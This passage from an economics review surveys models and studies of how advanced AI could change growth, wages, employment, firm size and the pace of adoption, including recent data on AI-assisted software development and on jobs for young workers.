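In the models Trammell and Korinek review, growth accelerates because machines can make more machines without being limited by the supply of human labour. If each machine builds one copy of itself a year, the stock doubles annually, and if technology improves until each builds two, it triples annually. This requires only that the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour be above one, so machines don't strictly have to do everything.

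Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate. If AI also does all scientific work, output grows faster than computing, but its growth rate is a constant multiple of computing's. If computing grows by 30 percent a year and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3, output would grow by 40 percent a year. That would be extraordinary but not explosive, because the rate stays the same. In Trammell and Korinek's version, higher output leads to more machines, so the growth rate can keep rising.

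Cunningham makes the case for very fast growth with simple arithmetic. Suppose AGI can do every human task, including physical ones through a robot, and the United States has 100 million human-equivalent AGIs in 2030, all the world's supply, and that number doubles every year. Once AGIs greatly outnumber people, the effective workforce also doubles annually. Cunningham puts the immediate gain in GDP at a third a year, but with a labour share of two-thirds, the standard formula gives 59 percent. Capital would then grow as well, so GDP would soon roughly double each year.

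Cunningham answers the objection about bottlenecks by saying that a remaining bottleneck would mean AGI had not arrived. This is consistent, but it makes the claim less useful as a forecast. A system could do 99 percent of human work and transform many industries without meeting the definition of AGI, and the arithmetic would not yet apply to it.

The same ambiguity affects a survey that Cunningham finds puzzling. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks", and the experts expected this to add only 1.5 percent to GDP growth compared with slow progress. Cunningham regards the scenario as close to AGI, but in it AI surpasses humans only in "most" tasks, and in a task model the difference between most and all can be enormous. The experts could believe in strong bottlenecks and still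 agree with Cunningham about an economy that had none. But the scenario includes robots that can navigate any home, so 1.5 percent implies either very strong bottlenecks or very slow adoption.

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues avoid this territory, because even the extreme one stops far short of full automation.

### What does superintelligence add?

Cunningham's arithmetic needs only many AIs, each about as good as a person. In these models, superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an economic break.

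Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much faster a field of research would advance with better AI. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the other tasks act as bottlenecks. In the main example, machines initially do half of the tasks and account for a third of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table shows how much faster research could advance if machines became infinitely productive.

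| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | No limit |

The estimate in the first row is optimistic because it assumes that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up research by just 44 percent.

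Full automation without any gain in intelligence also has a limited effect. If AI took over every human task but was only as cost-effective as today's machines are at theirs, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Combining automation with gains in intelligence can speed up research far more. A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks. If it took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about a hundred times as productive to reach that speed, but at 80 percent they would need to become only about ten times as productive.

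The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. Jones co-wrote a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found roughly this value for the median field. But the study compared teams with different human members, and machines may combine differently. Jones also points out that computers can run a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Superintelligence might therefore transform pure mathematics, which is nearly all thinking, while drug development still had to wait for trials in patients.

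In Restrepo's formula, wages do not change if AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, because replacing a worker takes half as much computing but each unit of computing is worth twice as much. A worker's wage would fall if AI improved faster at that worker's job than at others. For example, if AI becomes twice as efficient only at accounting, an accountant's wage can fall by almost half.

In all of these models, superintelligence does human tasks faster or more cheaply. None has a separate category for work that no person could do at any speed. If a superintelligence found a way to produce energy that human scientists could never have discovered, the discovery would appear in the models only as a rise in productivity, and they don't predict how large that rise would be.

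### Physical work

Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines for any physical task and counts the energy those machines use as part of the computing, which makes robotics a question of cost. Trammell and Korinek go further and argue that full automation would eventually come even without rapid progress in AI. If someone can build a machine that does all human work, however expensive, and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually be cheaper than a worker. A machine that costs $500,000 a year would attract no buyers now, but it would if wages reached $600,000.

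That day could be very distant. If wages start at $50,000 and grow by 2 percent a year, they reach $500,000 in about 116 years. Until then, the economy still has physical bottlenecks, even if AI does all cognitive work.

In Korinek and Suh's fourth simulation, machines rapidly take over a large block of tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse almost as they do in the five-year scenario. Capital then accumulates until workers become scarce again after about nine years, and wages resume their growth. People living through the first few years could not easily tell this from a permanent collapse.

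### Work that customers want a person to do

People might keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work might be enough to keep labor's share of income high. In its example, people can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human performances. If the supply of performances stays at one unit per person, workers receive 9 percent of income when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52 percent when there are five, and 99 percent when there are ten. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that people would hardly pay for more of them, so they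 spend their money on performances instead.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", just as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved off the farms. In this sector, the person providing a service is part of its value.

Trammell doubts that machine-made goods will lose their share of spending. That would happen only if people got enough of them, and many people may never get enough of some, such as extra years of life. Armies and advertisers may keep buying more because their rivals do. Beaches and historical artefacts would also stay scarce, and would compete for people's money with human services such as concerts. Human services also take up a customer's time. Most people wouldn't choose a slow, bumpy horse over a car even if the horse were free, and a human performance may one day compare as badly with machine entertainment.

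The sector's current size gives little support to either side. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent. Cunningham points out that over the past two centuries people replaced local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings. But those substitutes were far cheaper, and cost would matter less to very rich people.

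Restrepo suggests asking whether patients would still insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Many might not insist. But people may not accept any amount of computing as a replacement for a human priest or chess opponent, in which case Restrepo's cap on wages would not apply to that work.

### Land and energy

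Robots would still need land, minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at under 5 percent of income and think the need for them would slow growth only slightly at first. In their model, if technology improves by 1 percent a year and the resource share is 5 percent, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year.

They also note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. But if energy use grew by 20 percent a year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 47 years.

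Scarce resources affect wages much sooner. In Korinek and Suh's most favourable scenario, people never run out of tasks. When they add a scarce resource that earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years, and workers stop being scarce after 25. The resource slows capital accumulation, so automation eventually outpaces it.

Competition for farmland and energy also undermines Restrepo's zone without AGI, because the people inside would need both and the owners of robots could outbid them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents combined would still rise. A farmer who owned land could therefore gain from AGI even if farm wages fell, while a labourer with no land could lose.

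## Can gradual gains in AI cause sudden economic change?

Steady progress in AI could also change an economy quickly at points short of full automation. The tax-preparation firm imagined earlier let all its reviewers go when its software's error rate fell by one percentage point. One firm doing this would hardly affect national statistics, so the economy would change suddenly only if many firms passed such a threshold at about the same time.

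### When AI becomes cheaper than a worker

The simplest threshold is in the task models, where a firm switches to AI once it costs no more than a worker. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

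Suppose AI can do a task but costs ten times as much as a worker. If its cost falls 13-fold a year, it will match the worker's after log 10 / log 13 = 0.90 years, or about eleven months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, at which rate this would take 12 to 17 months. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows from 75-fold a year when models first reach a given benchmark score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

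Total adoption of AI can be gradual or sudden even if every firm faces the same falling price. For example, two economies might each have 1,000 firms that employ one person apiece on some task. In the first, AI initially costs firms between 1 and 28,600 times as much as their worker, with firms spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. About 250 firms then switch to AI each year for four years. In the second, AI initially costs every firm between 10 and 12 times as much as its worker. No firm switches for ten months, and then all 1,000 switch in less than four weeks.

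Crossing points come close together when firms use the same AI model for the same work and pay similar wages. They also come closer together when the price of AI falls quickly. If call-centre workers earn ten times as much in one country as in another, AI undercuts the lower-paid workers about eleven months after the higher-paid ones. If the price of AI halved only every ten years, the gap would be 33 years.

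But the price of AI is only part of the cost of using it. One reader of Roodman and Bye objected that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for people to approve the results. Suppose a worker charges $20 for a task, AI costs $200, and someone has to check the AI's work. If the check costs $5, AI becomes the cheaper option in about a year. If the check costs $19, that takes about two years, and if it costs $21, AI never becomes cheaper, even if the AI itself is free. Tasks with different checking costs would therefore be automated at different times. But a cheaper way of checking could make many tasks worth automating at once, without any improvement in the AI that does them.

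If many firms replaced workers with software at once, the effect would appear in employment before it appeared in output. Jones and Tonetti's result implies that a firm saves nothing by switching when the software and the worker cost the same. Six months later, at Epoch AI's rate of price decline, the software would cost about 28 percent of what the worker did. Thousands of people could lose their jobs in a month while GDP rose smoothly.

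### Steps that depend on one another

These calculations treat each task separately, but many products are worth little if any one step goes wrong. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model of such production after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out capital, output is:

Y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker when every task is done perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that remains after one task. All-or-nothing scoring of test answers uses the same arithmetic.

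Because the qualities multiply, the gain from improving one task depends on the quality of all the others. Suppose a product takes ten tasks and better AI raises the quality of one from 0.90 to 0.99. The product gains about 8 percent of its full value if the other nine are at 0.99, but about 1 percent if they are at 0.80. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, since a firm with good workers in every other job will pay most for a good worker in the remaining job. Likewise, a firm that has improved most of its tasks has the most to gain from improving the next, so adoption can speed up as it proceeds.

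Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one. This assumption fits AI less well, because a firm can often run a cheap model many times and keep the best answer.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. Suppose a job has two tasks whose qualities multiply. A worker who splits the day between them does each at quality 1, while one who spends all day on a single task does it at quality 2. Each unit of output sells for $100, the worker costs $80 a day, and AI costs $5 a day for each task it does. The firm's daily profit is then:

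| Quality of AI | No automation | AI does one task | AI does both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| 0.6 | $20 | $35 | $26 |
| 1.0 | $20 | $115 | $90 |
| 1.4 | $20 | $195 | $186 |
| 1.6 | $20 | $235 | $246 |

The firm automates one task when AI quality passes about 0.53. As quality rises from there to 1.5, the combined output of the worker and the AI grows from about one unit a day to three, and the firm could afford to give the worker a large pay rise. Just past 1.5, the firm makes more money without the worker. Raising the worker's pay to $100 would lower that threshold to about 1.22.

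Gans and Goldfarb point out that firms may also have to automate several tasks together. If the worker in this example costs $90 from the start, AI first becomes worthwhile at a quality of about 0.45, but only if it does both tasks. Automating just one task at that quality would turn a profit of $10 into a loss of $5.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay that Imas co-wrote, adds the cost of installing the technology. If automating any task costs $10 million, the last task in a job is the most attractive one to automate, because doing so saves the whole salary. The essay therefore concludes that truck drivers are more at risk than management consultants, even though AI can help with more of a consultant's tasks. A reader commented that such workers become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

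This makes the loss of a particular job abrupt, but the effect on the economy would be noticeable only if many jobs had the same last task. Truck driving is a plausible case, because about 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living and long-haul work is mostly driving. In consulting, by contrast, the last human task may be different at every firm.

The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose processing an insurance claim takes three steps, and a person can do each for $2. AI does the first and last for almost nothing but needs $3 for the middle one, and someone has to review the work, for $1.50, after each unbroken run of AI steps. If a person does the middle step, each claim needs two reviews and costs about $5. If AI does all three steps, the claim needs one review and costs about $4.50. The firm therefore saves money by giving AI the middle step, even though a person does that step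 for less.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) call such a run of steps a chain. In the insurance example, the person's last step goes to AI once AI can do it for less than $3.50, before AI's cost falls to the person's $2. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones, as their model predicts. This could be partly because neighbouring steps tend to be similar.

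### How large a firm can grow

AI could also change which firms survive. Economists have asked since the 1930s why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) trace much of the answer to human limits. People communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and often need supervision because most would rather not work. AI agents could pass information to each other almost instantly, and developers could in principle train them not to shirk.

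Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build this difference into a model. Every worker, human or AI, has some level of competence at tasks and a separate skill at coordinating with others, y. Their example economy has 14 people:

| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

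A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills in coding and writing. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8 because weak writing limits the whole product. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is also 5. Coders and writers working together can therefore outperform an AI that is more competent than either alone.

For a firm with m workers, output per worker is:

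competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the net cost of coordination, which keeps increasing with size if y is below 1. Output per worker is highest where one more worker adds as much through the second factor as the third takes away. This happens when 1 + m = 1.75/(1−y), so the best firm size is:

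m* = 1.75/(1−y) − 1

The table shows this size, along with output per worker for a firm whose competence is 1.

| Average coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Approaches 5.75 |

As coordination rises from 0.75 to 1, output per worker only about doubles, but the best firm size goes from six people to unlimited. Above 1, output per worker also grows without limit as the firm expands. Higher competence raises output at every firm size but doesn't change which size is best.

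### Four levels of AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each, and distinguish four regimes. "Minimal AGI" is at least as good as the average person at working alone and at coordination, but it does not beat the best person at every task and its coordination stays below 1. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at both tasks, but its coordination does not pass 1. "Supercooperative" AI passes 1 in coordination but does not beat the best specialists at every task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats everyone at both tasks and in coordination, where it also passes 1.

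| | AI task skill | AI coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

When minimal AGI arrives, nobody loses a job, but specialists' wages fall by 30 percent, from 4.15 to 2.90. Human teams are still far more productive than AI teams, but firms can copy AI as often as they like, and the extra output lowers the price of what everyone sells from 0.30 to about 0.20.

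A specialist's wage falls by some measures but not others. Wages here are measured in units of what an AI copy costs. The specialist's pay falls relative to the cost of computing and to the 0.25 that a person can get by not working for a firm. It does not fall relative to the things that AI has made cheaper, and it can buy about 14.4 units of the firm's product afterwards, up from 13.8 before.

Supercompetent AI makes coordinators better paid than specialists, because a person who helps AI copies work together now adds more than one who codes or writes. Supercooperative AI reverses this, and about one coordinator's job disappears. The economy has a large market that can absorb almost any amount of output and a small one that saturates quickly. Once AI coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. The small market can't support a firm of that size, so specialists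 keep jobs there even under superintelligence. Imas and colleagues calculate this only for AI just past the superintelligence threshold and leave open what happens if it improves further.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To compare how jobs disappear, Imas and colleagues raise what people can get outside firms from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of an AI copy. At that level, coordinators have no jobs from the start, so the results cover only specialists.

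In one simulation, people and AI work in the same firm. AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its task skill rises from 3. The firm's specialist workforce shrinks from 4.6 to 2.4 by the time AI's skill reaches 3.15, and to zero at about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) The decline has no jumps, but it takes only a 10 percent improvement in AI's skill. If AI improved that much in a month, the loss would be sudden for the workers.

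In the other simulation, AI's task skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852. At that point, firms that use only AI become cheaper than firms that use only people, the human firms close, and specialist employment drops to zero.

The AI counts as minimal AGI both before and after this collapse. It is less than half as good at coding as the human coders, and its coordination is well below 1. Someone watching for AI to enter a new regime would therefore see no change when all the specialists lost their jobs. The fall in wages from 1.14 to 1 as the threshold approaches would be some warning. By then, specialists earn no more than they could elsewhere, so in the model losing their jobs doesn't reduce their income. Real workers who lose their jobs usually can't find equally good ones right away.

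The drop is complete partly because the human teams are identical, so AI overtakes them at the same point. Suppose one six-person team had a competence of 4.5 and the other 5.5, instead of 5 each. If firms could use only people or only AI, then by the paper's formulas the first team would close when AI coordination reached about 0.81 and the second when it reached about 0.89. With thousands of different teams, employment could fall fairly smoothly.

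More generally, Imas and colleagues show that in an economy with one type of human worker, firms mix people and AI if a mixed team does better than the average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm, and they replace people gradually. If a mixed team does worse, firms specialise, and people lose their jobs when all-AI firms undercut all-human ones. Better AI coordination can move an economy from the first case to the second, so unemployment could rise slowly at first and then suddenly.

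### What depends on the formulas

Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios that follow from the model's assumptions, "not empirical forecasts". They also call the formula for output per worker "a little 'ad hoc'". The best sizes of 6 and 57 depend on 1.75, a number they chose for the example. If it were 1, the best size at a coordination of 0.75 would be 3. The wages in the table and the threshold of 0.852 also depend on the skills, costs and demand they chose.

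The shift to giant firms holds for a much wider range of formulas. It requires that doubling the number of AI copies in a large firm more than doubles its output. Even then, Imas and colleagues prove that production becomes concentrated only as the market grows without limit. They expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to prevent such extreme concentration in practice. If doubling a firm's workers and machines exactly doubles its output, firm size no longer matters and their model reduces to an ordinary task model.

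Current AI appears to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimates that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by about 39 to 60 percent. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents. Most benchmarks score one agent at a time, so they could miss an improvement in coordination that matters a great deal to firms. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output changes as the number of identical copies grows, with computing power per copy held fixed.

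## Does slow adoption spread out the effects?

These models set their thresholds by assuming that a firm switches to AI as soon as switching is profitable. Real firms take longer, because they have to work out what the technology can do, retrain their staff and satisfy regulators. If diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is slow enough, even a sudden jump in capability could affect the economy gradually.

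### A jump without a shock

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which obviously worked and soon changed world politics. They expect no such moment for AGI, because AI affects the economy only once people use it. Companies first have to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to adapt their laws. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3 percent, though it lasted remarkably long.

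If AI became able overnight to raise output by 20 percent and firms took twenty years to adopt it, annual growth would be only about one percentage point higher, which people could easily mistake for good luck. But slow adoption smooths the effect only if firms adopt at different times. If a regulator banned AI diagnosis until 2035 and then allowed it everywhere, every hospital could switch in the same year to software that had kept improving during the ban. The delay would then have made the change larger and more sudden. For the effects to be spread out across the economy, the obstacles to adoption must therefore vary between industries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this, since they think products that can automate most tasks may arrive at vastly different times in different sectors.

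They also think that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describes the world more than an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so a laboratory test can't settle the question.

AI could spread faster than electricity did because it needs no new wiring. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), repeats a finding that 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours in August 2024. Rebuilding a job around a chatbot can be expensive, even though trying one costs almost nothing.

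### Why productivity can fall first

Before electrification, one large engine drove all the machines in a factory through belts. Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers redesigned the old one.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that such redesign makes measured productivity dip before it rises, tracing a J shape. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a month, and their firm moves ten of them to reorganising the work around AI. Output falls to 90. Official statistics mostly leave out the value of the new procedures and skills, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Once the reorganisation is complete, the 100 workers produce 115 units. Measured productivity has then risen 28 percent from its low point, but only 15 percent from where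 it started. It could therefore surge without any recent jump in AI capability.

The economist Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, thinks some firms are now in the dip. The Chinese-language article *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired many people to explore AI but have no extra output yet. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

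The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss AI over weak productivity. But weak productivity is not evidence that a boom is coming, because a technology that never raised productivity would produce the same dip.

### When people have to check the work

Even a fully reorganised firm may need people to check what AI produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They sort work into four zones:

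| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If a lawyer takes eight hours to draft a contract and one hour to check a draft, instant drafting lets the lawyer finish eight times as many contracts. A better AI cannot raise that number unless checking also gets faster. Catalini and colleagues think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check the results in seconds.

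The limit applies to useful output, which official statistics may not capture. A firm under pressure from competitors may skip the checks, and Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy" in which recorded output rises sharply while much of it fails to do what people wanted. They also expect a shortage of people who can check the work, because people learn to judge work by first doing the simple tasks that AI is now taking over. Using AI to check AI may give false confidence, since both can miss the same errors.

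Their model largely assumes that checking stays slow. That assumption fits mathematics and programming poorly, since a computer can check many of the answers.

### Could AI remove the delays itself?

These delays exist largely because people have to do the adapting. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that defenders of a faster timetable might reply that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure them. It could read a firm's records, learn its procedures and ask colleagues about the rest, as a new employee does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI equivalent of a star engineer, including its judgement and unwritten knowledge. The firm would then have to train that worker only once. If the copies also coordinated well, the firm could grow without the management problems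 that limit human organisations.

AI can spread without old firms changing if new firms replace them. An AI-run company with 1 percent of a market that doubled its share every year would have more than half of the market in under six years. That is much faster than the decades Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

This reply is strongest for services that a company can sell online with few legal restrictions. A new AI-run hospital would still need a building, a licence, insurance and patients who trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that liability, regulation and customers' caution should and will slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. An AI that installs itself also has to learn on the job, and the best models were only beginning to do that in the board-game tests of autumn 2026.

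Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved somewhat closer to their critics. In their 2025 essay, they wrote that even a long-term transformation of the economy was uncertain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they treat each bottleneck as "the *starting point* of analysis". For example, if AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they ask whether simulated trials or different regulations could shorten the wait.

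This makes the history of electricity a weaker guide, because governments and firms can remove some of the obstacles if the reward is large enough. Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. The 2025 essay had conceded that this could bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if widespread adoption came more slowly. So far they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

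### What happened in software

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

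The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI and by about 50 percent after months of use. Two other statistical methods give an average gain of only 14 to 18 percent, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

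During the study, Anthropic released two models that many programmers regarded as large advances, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Developers who used AI pulled no further ahead of those working without it after either release. This is weak evidence that a jump in capability had a smooth effect, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the later release, and the comparison cannot detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. Part of the company's gain did reach all developers together in early 2026, and the researchers cannot say how much of that part came from AI.

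Checking became a bottleneck, as Catalini and colleagues would predict. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded by giving much of the checking to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
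| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the company could safely relax the limit. But this measure would miss code that works today and will be hard to maintain in five years. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no cap on spending for AI tools, and the gains in its older code were small and statistically uncertain.

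Diffusion within this company took months. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90 percent during the study, with the fastest rise after Opus 4.5 came out. The decades that Kapoor and Narayanan describe are for a whole economy, where most firms are less eager to adopt AI.

Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows output after adopting all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

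| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a usable product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the economy.

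Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Unlike the study by He and colleagues, this one found that the gains coincided with the release of major new models. Better models may therefore raise coding activity quickly even where the output of finished products changes slowly.

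### Growth and productivity

AI's clearest effect on US growth so far comes from building it, not from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US GDP, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the spending encouraged by higher AI-related share prices brings the figure to about 0.6 percent.

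These numbers exclude any gain in productivity. Furman believes AI has begun to raise it but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he put AI's total contribution since 2019 at about half a percentage point, which is less than a tenth of a point a year, while US labour productivity grew by about 2.1 percent a year. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD was more sceptical. He told Feng that total factor productivity did not explain the growth of 2024 and 2025 and had fallen in 2026.

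Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review they mostly completed in June. They conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a small national effect is unsurprising. A small effect fits slow diffusion, the falling part of a J-curve, and a task model with strong bottlenecks about equally well.

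### Jobs and pay

Studies of employment find little change overall but some signs of weaker employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. There was no such fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19 percent in the August 2026 update.

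The 19 percent fall is relative to other occupations, so it could result from employment falling by 10 percent in exposed occupations and growing by 11 percent in others, without a fifth of these workers losing their jobs. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they leave out technology firms. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

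French data show a similar pattern. According to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. But fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

AI has had no visible effect yet on unemployment among recent US college graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a large household survey from June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when people who wanted a job but were not looking for one were counted as unemployed.

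Both findings can be true. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but became a teacher instead would widen the gap in the payroll data without being unemployed. An economy could absorb many such changes, at least while other employers are hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employ rather than how much they pay. In many of the task models, by contrast, everyone keeps working and only wages adjust. An economist who looked only for falling wages could therefore miss the first effects.

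### After the AGI declarations

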